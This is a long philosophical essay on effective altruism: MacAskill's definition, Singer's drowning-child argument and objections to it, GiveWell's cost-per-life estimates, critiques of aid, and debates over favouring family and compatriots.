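# Effective altruism's impartial welfare maximisation and its moral rivals

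## What effective altruism claims and which moral premises it uses

Effective altruism is a philosophy and a social movement whose members try to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and then use it that way. The movement grew up in Oxford around two organisations: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income for life to the charities they think most cost-effective, and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. In 2011 the two set up a shared parent body, the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose name spread to the movement. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, dates the choice of name to 3 December 2011 and lists the seventeen people who took part, including himself. The movement's ideas were older, and many members had first met them in a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, which compares people in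 distant famines to a child drowning in a nearby pond.

Nobody knows how many effective altruists there are, but the community's own survey drew 3,567 respondents in 2022 and 2,078 in 2024, and about 3,500 people had taken the Giving What We Can pledge by around 2018. The money is easier to trace because much of it comes from a few donors. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grantmaker, directed $350 million to the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2022 (Chappell 2023, *Why Not Effective Altruism?*). The main causes are global health, farm animals and risks of global catastrophe, including pandemics and advanced AI. Members disagree about which causes to prioritize. In the 2024 survey, over a third of respondents put climate change near the top, and about as many thought it should get little or no funding (Rethink Priorities 2025, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members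 prioritize?*).

### MacAskill's definition

For years the movement had no agreed definition. MacAskill, a philosopher, led the drafting of one for the Centre and then wrote a more exact version for academic readers. He set out to design a concept that fitted what members already did and that people of many moral outlooks could use. He defines effective altruism as two projects. The first is research that uses evidence and careful reasoning to find out how a unit of resources can do the most good. The second is acting on the findings. He provisionally takes "good" to mean welfare (how well lives go for those who live them), with everyone's welfare counting equally.

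The maximising part of the definition applies only to resources that a person has already put aside for doing good. If she has put aside £500, the project concerns which use of that money does the most good. The definition does not cover whether she should have put aside £5,000. Singer went further, holding that a fully ethical life means doing the most good one can.

MacAskill also calls the project "science-aligned", a term that covers theoretical models, rigorous argument, surveys and ordinary fact-finding as well as randomised controlled trials. Critics have sometimes taken it to mean that effective altruists trust only the trials. MacAskill calls that view naive, since no one can run a trial to find the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries.

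The clause on impartiality and welfare contains the moral substance, and MacAskill gives it a formal test. Suppose worlds A and B contain the same finite set of people. If each person in A can be paired with a different person in B who has the same welfare, then A and B are equally good. In symbols, if $w_A(i)$ and $w_B(i)$ are person $i$'s welfare in each world, the worlds are equally good whenever some reordering $\pi$ of the people gives $w_A(i) = w_B(\pi(i))$ for every $i$.

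*Effective Altruism*, an encyclopedia entry by MacAskill and Pummer (2020), compares two outcomes for three people. In the first, Anya has 1 unit of welfare, Basilio has 10 and Chloe has 100. In the second, Chloe has 1, Anya has 10 and Basilio has 100. Each person in the first outcome can be paired with someone who has the same welfare in the second: Anya with Chloe, Basilio with Anya, and Chloe with Basilio. The outcomes are therefore equally good, and no further fact about the three people, such as Chloe being the reader's sister, could change that.

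This condition rules out giving extra weight to relatives or compatriots when ranking outcomes. It also rules out giving weight to anything other than welfare. If two worlds contain the same people at the same levels of welfare, and only one has rainforests, they count as equally good. The condition does not rank Anya's outcome against one in which all three people have 37 units. Both outcomes total 111, so a utilitarian ranks them equally, while a prioritarian, who gives more weight to benefits for the worse off, prefers the even spread. Both views satisfy the condition. It does not apply to worlds with different people in them, which is where the hardest disputes about the future begin. Read strictly, it also forbids counting a hen's welfare for less than an equal amount of a person's, although MacAskill lists different weightings of different creatures among the views he means to allow.

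He calls this tentative. His working assumption is that, because there are now so many cheap ways to benefit others, whatever best promotes welfare is roughly what best promotes the good, even if the good includes other things. If the community came to think otherwise, he would drop the reference to benefiting others from the definition. The community's leaders agreed less on this part of the definition than on others. In a 2015 poll, 52.5 per cent of them wanted it to include impartiality and welfarism and 25 per cent did not.

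Finally, the definition contains no "ought". It does not require people to give any particular amount, or even require those who do give to give where the money does more good. In the same poll, 80 per cent opposed any mention of required sacrifice, and 70 per cent wanted no moral claims of any kind. MacAskill also has a practical reason for leaving obligation out. Giving What We Can had tried presenting its pledge both as an obligation and as an opportunity, and its staff had the impression that presenting it as an opportunity worked much better.

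### The premises and the theories that dispute them

Effective altruists rely mainly on six premises when they apply the definition. Each premise has a weak form that adherents of most moral theories could accept and a strong form that many of them reject.

| Premise | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | A stranger's welfare gives everyone some reason to help, wherever the stranger lives | Nobody may favour family, friends or compatriots for their own sake |
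| Welfarism | Welfare is one of the things that make outcomes good | Nothing else makes outcomes good |
| Aggregation | Numbers matter when the benefits are of similar size | Enough tiny benefits outweigh any large one |
| Maximisation | Other things equal, it is better to do more good than less | Everyone must always do the most good possible |
| Equal concern for future people | The welfare of people who will exist anyway counts as much as ours | Creating extra happy people makes the world better, as improving lives does |
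| Expected value | Probabilities matter when outcomes are uncertain | A tiny chance of an enormous good can beat a certain moderate one |

Utilitarians come closest to accepting everything in the right-hand column. They are consequentialists, who judge acts only by how good their outcomes are, and they hold that the right act produces the greatest total welfare. Deontologists think some acts, such as killing or lying, are wrong even when they would lead to the best outcome, and most also think people are often permitted to do less good than they could. Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if no one could justify it to each person it affects. Because they consider people one at a time, they are wary of adding small benefits together. Virtue ethicists start with character and ask what a generous or just person would do. Care ethicists start with relationships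 and dependence, and they regard attention to particular people as central to morality, though a strict impartialist might consider it a bias.

### A project or a moral theory?

MacAskill and Pummer argue that effective altruism is something people do, while utilitarianism is a theory of which acts are right. They therefore call it a category mistake to describe effective altruism as utilitarianism under a new name, as critics often do. A person can pursue effective altruism alongside other projects, even while believing that natural beauty matters for its own sake.

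Effective altruism and utilitarianism also differ in content. Utilitarians believe that people must give up their own interests whenever others would gain more, that no means are off limits in themselves, and that the good is simply the sum of welfare. Effective altruists can deny all three. MacAskill and Pummer make the second difference explicit by including the words "without violating constraints" in their definition of effective altruism.

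The defence that effective altruism is a project, and so cannot be false, answers some objections. People may well be morally free to do less than the most good, but a project can be worthwhile without being obligatory. Still, effective altruists recommend theirs to strangers with some urgency, and that recommendation can be mistaken.

MacAskill and Pummer accept that moral claims can support or oppose a project such as effective altruism. They support it with what they call the minimal view, that everyone has some reason to benefit others, whatever their race, gender or nationality. The larger the benefit, the stronger this reason, so it is strongest for whatever would help others most. The view holds only other things being equal, and other reasons may outweigh this one. They expect consequentialists, deontologists, contractualists and virtue ethicists all to be able to accept it.

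They are probably right about that. But MacAskill had considered including much the same claim in his definition and rejected it as too thin to be interesting, and he seems right too. A woman who spends all her spare money on her children and a local choir can fully accept the minimal view, because it leaves open how strong her reasons to help strangers are. On MacAskill's account, effective altruism is distinctive because its members choose to ask how to do the most good, and because of the answers they reach.

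Choosing which causes to fund requires much stronger moral premises than the minimal view supplies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy spent $118 million on global health and development, $43 million on risks from advanced AI and $27 million on farm animals. Defending this division requires some view of how benefits to different individuals add up, how much a hen's suffering matters, and what the lives of future people are worth. MacAskill and Pummer reply that finding the best view of these matters is part of the project. That is a fair defence of their definition, but the grants still depend on the stronger premises. A critic who shows that one of those premises is false therefore has an objection to much of what effective altruists actually do.

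Berkey, in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, thinks the movement cannot do without moral claims. Its members criticise people who spend heavily on luxuries, and donors who favour opera houses or wealthy universities over far more cost-effective charities. Berkey explains this criticism by attributing four core commitments to them. They hold that people's needs and interests give others strong reasons to act, that those needs matter equally wherever people live, that evidence should guide attempts to improve the world, and that the well-off have at least some obligations to help, whether or not they have already decided to give.

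The fourth is the contested one, and Berkey acknowledges that it contradicts MacAskill's account. Without it, he argues, effective altruists have no grounds for criticising a rich person who gives nothing, or one who sincerely cares more about opera than about malaria. They also could not recruit people by moral persuasion, and would start to look like a club for people who happen to like cost-effective charity. He finds it hard to imagine anyone in the civil rights movement thinking that support for its values was optional. He also describes a multi-millionaire who gives 0.1 per cent of her income to very well-chosen charities. Surely she is not an effective altruist, and Berkey thinks this is because the commitment to equal concern requires a real sacrifice.

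Surveys of the community give him some support. In 2017, 56.5 per cent of respondents saw effective altruism as more a duty or obligation, and 37.7 per cent saw it as more an opportunity. In 2015, when respondents could also answer "both", 42 per cent did.

Berkey's examples do not establish an obligation. MacAskill and Pummer can exclude the multi-millionaire without one, since on their view being an effective altruist depends on how much one engages in the project, much as being a fast runner depends on running fast enough. One can also criticise a choice as worse without calling it wrong, a point Chappell makes about acts beyond the call of duty. Someone who gives generously to a middling charity may deserve only praise and yet have made a kind of mistake if a better charity was available at the same cost, even if other people have no standing to blame her for it.

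Chappell calls the philosophy behind effective altruism "beneficentrism", the view that promoting the general welfare is "deeply important" and belongs among a person's central life projects. He also describes it as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". Utilitarians think beneficence is the whole of fundamental morality, but a beneficentrist can combine it with special duties to her family, a ban on using people as means, or permission to keep most of her income. Chappell claims that taking part is morally better than not taking part, but he doesn't argue that anyone is obliged to do so. He thinks this claim alone separates him from the movement's fiercest critics, who don't seem to him to regard the project as good at all.

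That last inference is shaky, because a critic may share the ideal and still think that the organisations built around it do harm. But beneficentrism seems to be about the right strength. It goes beyond the minimal view, since the woman with the choir has to reject it or change her life somewhat, but it demands less than Berkey's obligations. It is also a moral claim that people can dispute, since someone may agree that strangers' welfare matters but deny that promoting it has to be central to a good life. It doesn't settle how to choose between malaria nets and preventing extinction, which requires bringing back some of the controversial claims.

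### What effective altruists and philosophers believe

Effective altruism's membership does not yet reflect the full range of moral outlooks, even if the movement is open to all of them. Of the 1,843 respondents to the 2017 survey, 52.8 per cent leaned towards utilitarianism and 12.6 per cent towards other forms of consequentialism. Only 5.2 per cent leaned towards virtue ethics and 3.9 per cent towards deontology. The remaining quarter had no opinion or did not know the terms. The survey was open to anyone, so the sample was not random, and some respondents may have misunderstood the labels. MacAskill met one who thought utilitarianism covered any theory that a utility function can represent.

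The newest published figure on moral theory seems to be from 2019, when Rethink Charity collected 2,513 valid responses, again from a non-random sample, and reported that 80.7 per cent identified with consequentialism, especially the utilitarian kind. The movement had not necessarily become more consequentialist since 2017, when a quarter of respondents were undecided and consequentialists made up 88 per cent of the rest. Later surveys have had little room for philosophical questions, the survey's staff said in a discussion of *Proposal*, which suggests that the movement run a philosophers' survey on itself. They also mentioned that they had not published some of the answers they did have.

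Professional philosophers are much more evenly split. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, the latest edition, asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 36.99 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32.05 per cent deontology and 30.56 per cent consequentialism. Respondents could endorse more than one theory, and only 21.42 per cent chose consequentialism alone.

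The contrast does not show that effective altruism presupposes consequentialism. A utilitarian has an obvious motive to join, while a deontologist may accept every premise that joining requires and still have other priorities. But the contrast is relevant to how members are likely to answer the questions that the definition leaves open, since four in five of them start from the same family of theories and most philosophers start from others. The PhilPapers survey also asked whether one should push a man off a footbridge to save five people on the track below. Of the respondents, 56.03 per cent said no and 21.95 per cent said yes.

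## The argument that distance does not lessen the duty to help

The minimal view, that everyone has some reason to benefit others wherever they live, owes much of its appeal to Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees, and Singer asked what people in rich countries ought to do. Keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, or about £52 each, and the world had so far given about £65 million. Singer concluded that people who could afford to give and didn't were doing wrong, whereas most people at the time would have said only that they were failing to be generous.

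His argument has three premises:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of "comparable moral importance", they ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death, at no comparable sacrifice, by giving to famine relief.

Singer doesn't argue for premise 1, and tells anyone who rejects it to stop reading. Premise 2 requires less than it may seem to. A sacrifice of comparable importance can be an equally bad effect, the loss of an equally important good, or an act that is wrong in itself. The premise therefore doesn't require a surgeon to kill one person to save five patients, since the killing would be wrong in itself. Nor does it require us to make contented people happier. Sinclair points out in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others* that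 a duty always to bring about the best outcome would be stronger.

The list gives the strong version of the premise, but there is also a moderate version, which says that people ought to prevent something very bad when they can do so without sacrificing "anything morally significant". Suppose an amateur cellist has saved $4,000 for a better instrument, and the same money would save a child's life. She ought to give the money away under the strong version, because a better cello matters less than a life, but she may be free to keep it under the moderate version if playing a good cello is a significant part of her life. Singer believes the strong version. He offers the moderate one because he considers it undeniable and thinks it would still transform rich societies, since new clothes bought for show are not morally significant.

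The moderate version is vague, though. Cold, wet trousers are a small loss of welfare, and if every loss counted as morally significant, the principle would not require anyone to wade into a pond to save a child. "Morally significant" must therefore mean above some size, which Singer never gives. Two people can accept the moderate version and still disagree about the cello, foreign holidays and most of what they buy.

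### The pond and the principle

Singer presents the drowning child as an application of the moderate version of his principle. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a death. Readers often infer the principle from the example instead, but that inference is weaker than it feels. Sinclair notes that the example has far more intuitive power than the principle, and the extra certainty doesn't carry over, because other principles fit the example just as well. For instance, a duty to rescue people whose emergencies we come across, when doing so takes little sacrifice, would cover the child but not distant people in Bengal.

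Some philosophers therefore argue directly from the rescue case. If giving to a distant charity resembles the rescue in every respect that matters, then anyone who condemns the passer-by for walking on should also condemn the person who doesn't give. Peter Unger argued more or less this way in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), as does Pummer in *The Rules of Rescue*. This argument needs no moral theory, but it fails if there is even one relevant difference between the pond and the donation.

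### The point of view of the universe

In his one paragraph on distance, Singer writes that anyone who accepts "any principle of impartiality, universalizability, equality, or whatever" cannot discount people for being far away. But universalizability does not rule that out. A rule is universalizable if it applies to everyone alike, and "help people within a mile of you" does. It names no particular person, and a Bengali can follow it as easily as a Londoner.

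Singer needs a claim about value, and the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had supplied one in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Sidgwick wrote that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good is no more important than another's, unless there are grounds for expecting more good in one case than in the other. He thought careful reflection would show this to be self-evident, but he also drew an analogy with prudence. A sensible woman doesn't care less about next year's toothache merely because it is next year's. Her good is made up of moments, and a moment's date doesn't change its importance. Sidgwick thought the general good was similarly made up of individual people's goods, and that it makes no difference whose good is whose. The analogy is imperfect, because the woman who endures the dentist today benefits next year, while someone who gives up a holiday for a stranger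 gets nothing back.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer offered a different kind of support in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). Natural selection would have led people to favour themselves, their kin and neighbours who might return a favour, whether or not this was justified. It had no obvious way of producing equal concern for strangers. They infer that evolution gives us reason to distrust the partial intuitions but not Sidgwick's axiom. This argument weakens the axiom's rivals but gives less support to the axiom itself, since a belief can escape one source of error and still be false. Equal concern might also just be sympathy that evolved in small groups and then spread.

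Even if the axiom is true, it concerns how important people's good is, and the argument needs a further claim to connect that with what anyone should do. Sidgwick added that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, but admitted that he could not refute an egoist who refused to do so. People may also have agent-relative reasons, such as parents' reasons to favour their own children. But these have little to do with distance, since hardly anyone thinks a father owes his daughter less once she has moved abroad.

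### Where the pond and the donation differ

Distance used to matter for practical reasons. A Londoner in 1800 could not learn of a famine in Bengal in time or get food there. Singer argues that fast communication and transport, with relief workers on the spot, have removed most of this excuse for not helping. The remaining question is whether distance matters in itself.

The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks distance may lessen the duty to help. In *Does Distance Matter Morally to the Duty to Rescue?* (2000), she imagines visiting a foreign country where many children are drowning in a pond. She alone can save one of them, by putting $500 into a machine that will scoop the child out. In one version she is standing at the pond, and in the other the pond is in a distant part of the country. Kamm finds the duty stronger when she is at the pond. She concludes that nearness can strengthen the duty,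 but not that people may ignore those far away.

Unger had already reached the opposite verdict using his own cases. In one, an injured stranger radios a passing driver from some miles away, and Unger judges that the driver has to help just as if they had met at the roadside. Sinclair reports a modern version from Pummer. A hiker sees on her phone that a boulder is rolling towards a stranger on the far side of a high wall, and for a fee she can tap a button that moves a bulldozer into its path. Pummer thinks distance makes no difference, so if she has to pay when the stranger is 10 feet away, she also has to pay when the stranger is 1,000 miles away.

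Kamm has a fair answer to such pairs: a factor can matter in one setting and not in another. Perhaps the wall and the phone remove whatever makes nearness important. But this answer makes her view harder to test, and ordinary intuition gives it little support. In five experiments for *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013), the psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann separated distance from things that usually go with it, such as belonging to the same group or being better able to help, and found that distance itself had no effect on how strong an obligation people felt. People's judgements can't settle the moral question, but Kamm's argument relies on them.

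Salience is a better candidate, since the passer-by sees the child struggling while the donor sees a figure on a website. Pummer adds a live video of the stranger screaming to the hiker's phone and finds that her duty is the same with or without it. Sinclair agrees that neither vividness nor nearness is decisive alone, but he thinks they are often signs of engagement with another person's plight, which he considers decisive. In his example, George, in New York, dials a wrong number and reaches Roman, a stranger in Massachusetts, who suffers a ruptured aneurysm while they are talking. George would wrong Roman badly by hanging up, despite the distance. A cyclist who fails to notice a five-year-old about to fall into a river beside the path commits no comparable wrong, though the child is close by. Sinclair thinks most potential donors are more like the cyclist than like George.

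The cyclist is a doubtful model for the potential donor, because he doesn't know about the child. Someone who has read about what charities can do knows of the need, at least in outline, and has either decided whether to help or avoided deciding. Sinclair is probably right that ignoring an appeal shows less contempt than hanging up on Roman would, and so deserves less blame, but it doesn't follow that the child's need gives the potential donor less reason to act.

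The pond also holds only one child, whereas the need for donations never ends. In *Sometimes There Is Nothing Wrong with Letting a Child Drown* (2015), Travis Timmerman imagines a case in which the need for rescue never ends either. Hackers are taking $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes until she reaches the bank. On the way she passes hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a drowning child, and each rescue takes five minutes. This happens every day for the rest of her life. Timmerman thinks Lisa may, at least once, leave a child to drown and do something for herself, such as going to the theatre. If so, the strong version of Singer's premise is false, because an evening at the theatre is not comparable in importance to a child's life.

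This case seems to me the most damaging, and it is also a problem for the moderate version. Losing $200 once may not be morally significant, but losing it thousands of times would take Lisa's whole livelihood. If she has to consider each rescue separately, she can never stop. If she can count the total, she may stop at some point, and how soon depends on how much one must give. Pummer allows for lifetime costs of this kind. But Timmerman's case concerns what Lisa may refuse to do. The last child she passes has as much at stake as the first, and gives her as strong a reason to help.

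Finally, the passer-by may be alone, while millions of people could give. Singer considers the argument that £5 from everyone in his position would have been enough for the refugees, so he owed only £5. He replies that this would follow if everyone else were giving £5, but they weren't. Likewise, a passer-by would still have a duty to help if other people were standing around the pond doing nothing. But Singer says that people who give after others have met most of the need are obliged to do less, since their money prevents less suffering.

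### What it costs to save a life

Premise 3 is empirical, and its popular form, that a few dollars save a life, is false. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, protecting a child from malaria with seasonal medicine costs about $7, and giving a child vitamin A supplements for a year costs about $2. Most of those children would have survived anyway. GiveWell (2024) published its calculations for one grant to the charity Malaria Consortium, which gives the medicine to children under five in Nigeria.

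| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly courses delivered | $3,000 ÷ about $1.37 | 2,189 |
| Children covered for the season | 2,189 ÷ 4.4 courses each | 498 |
| Yearly malaria deaths expected without the medicine | Nigerian death rates | 4.1 |
| Deaths in the high-transmission season | 70% of 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Deaths the medicine prevents | 46% of 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Lives saved after other funders react | Reduction of about a quarter | 1.0 |

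The 4.1 deaths include some among older, untreated children, because treating the youngest also reduces transmission to others. The 46 per cent comes from academic studies, while the 70 per cent is a rough estimate. GiveWell includes the last step because it expects a gift to lead other funders to move some money to other programmes. The presence of other helpers therefore changes what a donation achieves.

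GiveWell notes that this grant may be better value than its average. Its newest averages cover grants from 2022 to 2024 (GiveWell 2021, updated November 2025). They are $3,500 per life saved for vitamin A, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage vaccination and $5,500 for malaria nets. Costs also vary a great deal by location. Two grants for malaria medicine in March 2024 had estimated costs of about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo.

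These figures could be too low if the same frail children need saving every year. GiveWell examined this worry in *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* A summary under the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum puts GiveWell's estimate of the likely error at about 10 per cent, with a worst case of 80 per cent.

The price of helping will probably rise as funding grows. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and its partner Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, says that more funding lowers what each further dollar achieves, though he still expects GiveWell to find more good opportunities than it can fund.

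At about $4,000, saving a life costs as much as a used car, whereas Singer's passer-by ruined a set of clothes. Most donors don't save a child, since forty people giving $100 each would on average save one between them, and a donor who does save a child never learns which one. Pummer accepts that a reason to help weakens as the chance of success falls. None of this refutes the strong form of premise 3, since $4,000 is still worth far less than a life to most people in rich countries. The cost matters more for the moderate version, because many of them would find $4,000 significant.

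### Whether aid does harm

The economist Angus Deaton argues in *The Great Escape* (2013) that aid, unlike pulling a child out of a pond, often affects how a country is governed. A government that depends on taxes has to keep its citizens' consent, and foreign money makes that consent less necessary, especially where government is already bad. Deaton grants that health programmes have saved many lives, but he doubts that outsiders can produce development.

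Larry Temkin, a philosopher who had long supported aid, sets out related worries in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022). Charities hire away doctors and officials whom local institutions need, some of the money reaches corrupt rulers or armed groups, and aid agencies answer to donors more than to the people they serve. He also raises the possibility that each donation does some good while all of them together do harm. A study of a single programme would probably not detect that harm.

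Leif Wenar attacked effective altruism itself in a 2024 article for *Wired*. *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (Schliesser, 2024) describes the exchange that followed between Wenar and another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew. Pettigrew reconstructs Wenar's case as follows. GiveWell's charities have bad effects as well as good ones, and nobody can be sure in advance which they will have, so evaluators have had to withdraw some recommendations. Pettigrew replies that neither point is a reason to stop giving. He argues that most human action has mixed and uncertain effects, and that helping only in places one knows well would "abandon some of the people suffering most", since wealth and poverty are mostly in different places.

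Schliesser finds this convincing but thinks Pettigrew missed part of Wenar's argument. Wenar also claims that long-distance aid predictably benefits people with careers in aid agencies and distorts local incentives and power in ways that hurt the worst off. A predictable harm cannot be set aside as ordinary uncertainty. Schliesser still stipulates that GiveWell does more good than harm, and he doesn't criticise people who donate through it.

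How much these objections count against GiveWell's recommendations depends on how large the effects are, and none of the critics estimates that for the recommended programmes. The Nigerian calculation leaves out effects on government, which is probably a small omission for a $6.4 million grant to deliver malaria pills. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* records $427 million in a year across 32 countries, or about $13 million per country, which is unlikely to free any government from depending on its taxpayers. Deaton's argument applies better to large official aid. It may come to apply to GiveWell too, since $2 billion of the new money is for malaria, and part of it will go through the Global Fund, which works closely with national malaria programmes.

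Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, estimate that the fall in spending from the American aid cuts of 2025 may have caused between 500,000 and 1,000,000 deaths. The range is rough because they worked from budgets and did not count deaths. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that aid does nothing. It is easier to reconcile with Deaton's argument, because he was warning about roughly this situation, in which a country's clinics depend on a foreign budget.

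Singer faced a similar objection in 1972. Critics said saving the refugees would only postpone starvation, because population was growing faster than food supplies. He answered that anyone who believed this should pay for population control instead. Evidence that a programme does harm is likewise a reason to look for a better one or to pursue political reform. The reason to help would disappear only if nothing worked.

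The cellist therefore has as much reason to save a child in Borno as to save a stranger's child in the next street, if she could save either just as surely for the same $4,000. This does not yet show whether that reason is strong enough to make buying the cello wrong.

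## Favouring family, friends and compatriots

Suppose the cellist's daughter has crooked teeth that embarrass her, and straightening them would cost $4,000. Most people think the cellist may pay for this, even though they don't believe straight teeth matter as much as a child's life. Some would think less of her if she sent the money to Borno instead.

Whether the mother is failing to be impartial depends on which of three claims "impartiality" stands for:

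1. Equal value: a given amount of welfare is equally good, whoever has it.
2. Equal reasons: everyone has as much reason to promote a stranger's welfare as to promote her own child's by the same amount.
3. Impartial choice: people should make every decision by giving everyone's welfare the same weight.

MacAskill's definition commits effective altruists only to the view that everyone's welfare has equal value, because his pairing test ranks outcomes and doesn't settle what anyone has reason to do about them. The mother can agree that the world is no better if her daughter has straight teeth than if another girl does, and still think she has a reason to help her daughter that other people lack.

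Sidgwick went beyond his axiom of equal value when he added that a rational being must aim at good generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, last revised September 2026) quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who grants the axiom but doubts that it should dominate people's decisions, since each of us also has a life to lead. Partialists, who think that some favouritism is admirable or required in its own right, can take the same position. They can accept that everyone's good has equal value but deny that this gives each of us equal reason to promote everyone's good. They then have no cause to accept that choices must be impartial.

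Hardly anyone accepts that people should choose impartially between their family and strangers. William Godwin came close in 1793, when he argued that a person should leave his mother in a burning palace, if she were a chambermaid there, to save Archbishop Fénelon, whose writing would benefit thousands. "What magic is then in the pronoun 'my'," he asked. Most later utilitarians accept that everyone's welfare gives us equal reason to act, but think that people would do less good if they calculated before every act. Brad Hooker, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, looks for impartiality in how people justify and apply moral rules. A rule that parents must look after their own children can be both justified and applied impartially.

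In ordinary life, people mostly expect impartiality from those in certain roles. The encyclopedia describes a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She should judge the candidates on merit and care for her children equally, but she need not care for the candidates as she does for her children.

### One thought too many

Bernard Williams gave partialists their best-known example in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976). A man can rescue only one of two people in equal danger, and one of them is his wife. Charles Fried, who had introduced the case, thought it absurd to make the man toss a coin, but looked for a principle that would allow the man to save his wife. Williams thought the principle was unnecessary. If the man's motive is that she is his wife and that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has "one thought too many", and his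 wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

On a mild reading, Williams only means that the man shouldn't stop to consult a principle during the rescue. Utilitarians can agree, since someone may die if he hesitates. Susan Wolf defended a stronger reading in 2012. She thinks a loving husband might not make saving his wife conditional on its being morally permissible, even when he considers the matter calmly, years before any emergency. This stronger reading is a problem for Kantians as well as utilitarians.

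The stronger reading is hard to accept when the stakes are unequal. If the man could save his wife only by letting thirty schoolchildren die, it would be alarming for him never to wonder whether that was permissible. Williams made the danger equal, so his case supports preferring one's wife when the stakes are the same. It does little to settle a choice between straight teeth and a child's life, and donors who compare charities nearly always face unequal stakes.

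### What could justify partiality

In *The Ethics of Partiality*, Lange distinguishes permissions to favour people from duties to do so. Someone might be permitted to give an old friend two units of happiness rather than give a stranger five. She might also be required to help her sister before a stranger, even if the stranger's need was somewhat more urgent. Lange groups the usual justifications for partiality by whether they appeal to a person's projects, her relationships or the individuals she cares about.

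According to the projects view, we have reason to favour the people we love because they are part of what gives our lives their shape, and each of us has a special reason to carry on with our own life. Oddly, a father who sits up with his feverish son because fatherhood is one of his projects seems to be attending to himself. The view also implies that his reason should weaken if he tires of the project, which is when his son most needs him to have one.

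Samuel Scheffler bases partiality on relationships. To value a friendship for its own sake, he argues, is partly to see it as a source of reasons to do things for the friend. This explains why a bored father still has duties to his children. But members of a racist club also share a history and value it, so Scheffler needs a way to tell which relationships are worth valuing. Simon Keller adds in *Partiality* (2013) that people who visit a sick friend usually do so for the friend, not the friendship.

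Keller thinks that a person's special reason to visit a friend in hospital lies in the friend herself. This fits the experience of caring about someone, but the friend is no more valuable than the patient in the next bed, whom the visitor walks past. Keller replies that the relationship enables the visitor to have this special reason without being the reason itself. Even so, the relationship still largely explains why the visitor has a special reason to see the friend and not the other patient.

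These difficulties don't show that partiality is unjustified. Most of us are surer that parents may favour their children than we are of any theory about why. A more serious problem for someone deciding what to do with $4,000 is that none of the three views specifies how much partiality is permitted. In Lange's example, a friend gets two units when a stranger could have had five. The difference between straighter teeth and several decades of life is far larger, and anyone who defends the dental work would need to explain why the same view doesn't also permit luxuries such as a pony.

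### The utilitarian case for partial motives

Utilitarians hold that everyone's welfare gives us equally strong reasons to act, but they can still recommend favouring the people we love. Parents know what their own children need, and affection keeps them caring for those children even when they are exhausted. Peter Railton developed this idea in a 1984 essay on alienation. He describes Juan, who spends money on a trip to see his wife although the same money would do more good at Oxfam. Juan acts from love and doesn't calculate, but he is still a consequentialist because he would try to change his way of life if he came to believe that it did more harm than good. Railton allows that the trip may be the wrong act even though Juan is right to be the kind of person who takes it.

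Experiments on trust give this argument some support. In *The Costs of Being Consequentialist* (2018), Jim Everett and colleagues asked 2,086 participants across four studies to judge people who did or didn't put the greater good first. Participants preferred partial people to impartial ones as friends or spouses, but had no such preference for political leaders. The preference for partial friends and spouses was weaker than the distrust of people who would harm one person to save several.

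In *What We Owe to Family* (2020), Ryan McManus, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Liane Young found that participants thought better of a person who helped a stranger than of one who helped a relative, as long as she did not have to choose between them. When she did have to choose, they thought worse of her for choosing the stranger. If her job required impartiality, they thought worse of her for choosing the relative. In *Biased Benevolence* (2022), Kyle Fiore Law and colleagues found that even when helping a more distant person did more good, participants considered it less morally acceptable if someone closer lost out, and they cooperated less with the helper afterwards. A strictly impartial person may therefore lose other people's trust and cooperation, though this does not show that the participants' judgements were correct.

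A utilitarian also needs to know whether loving one's family leaves less concern for strangers. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger, and 176 demographically similar members of the public. All of them answered questionnaires about their moral values and how much moral concern they had for different beings. They also made 16 choices between a charity with a large effect and one with a smaller effect, knowing that one choice would direct a real $1 donation.

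| | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for friends and family | Lower than the public's | No significant difference |
| Concern for outsiders and stigmatised people | Higher | Higher |
| Belief in impartial beneficence | Highest of the three groups | Higher |
| Importance of loyalty to family | Lower | No such reduction |
| Importance of loyalty to one's group | No significant increase | Higher |

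The organ donors had undergone surgery for someone they didn't know, yet they cared about their friends and families as much as anyone else did. So great generosity to strangers doesn't require caring less about friends and family. Effective altruists who placed more value on family loyalty were less inclined towards impartial and effective giving on four of the measures, while those who placed more value on group loyalty were more inclined towards it on three. The effective altruists were also more willing to harm a few people to benefit many, scoring 0.96 standard deviations above the public and 1.18 above the organ donors.

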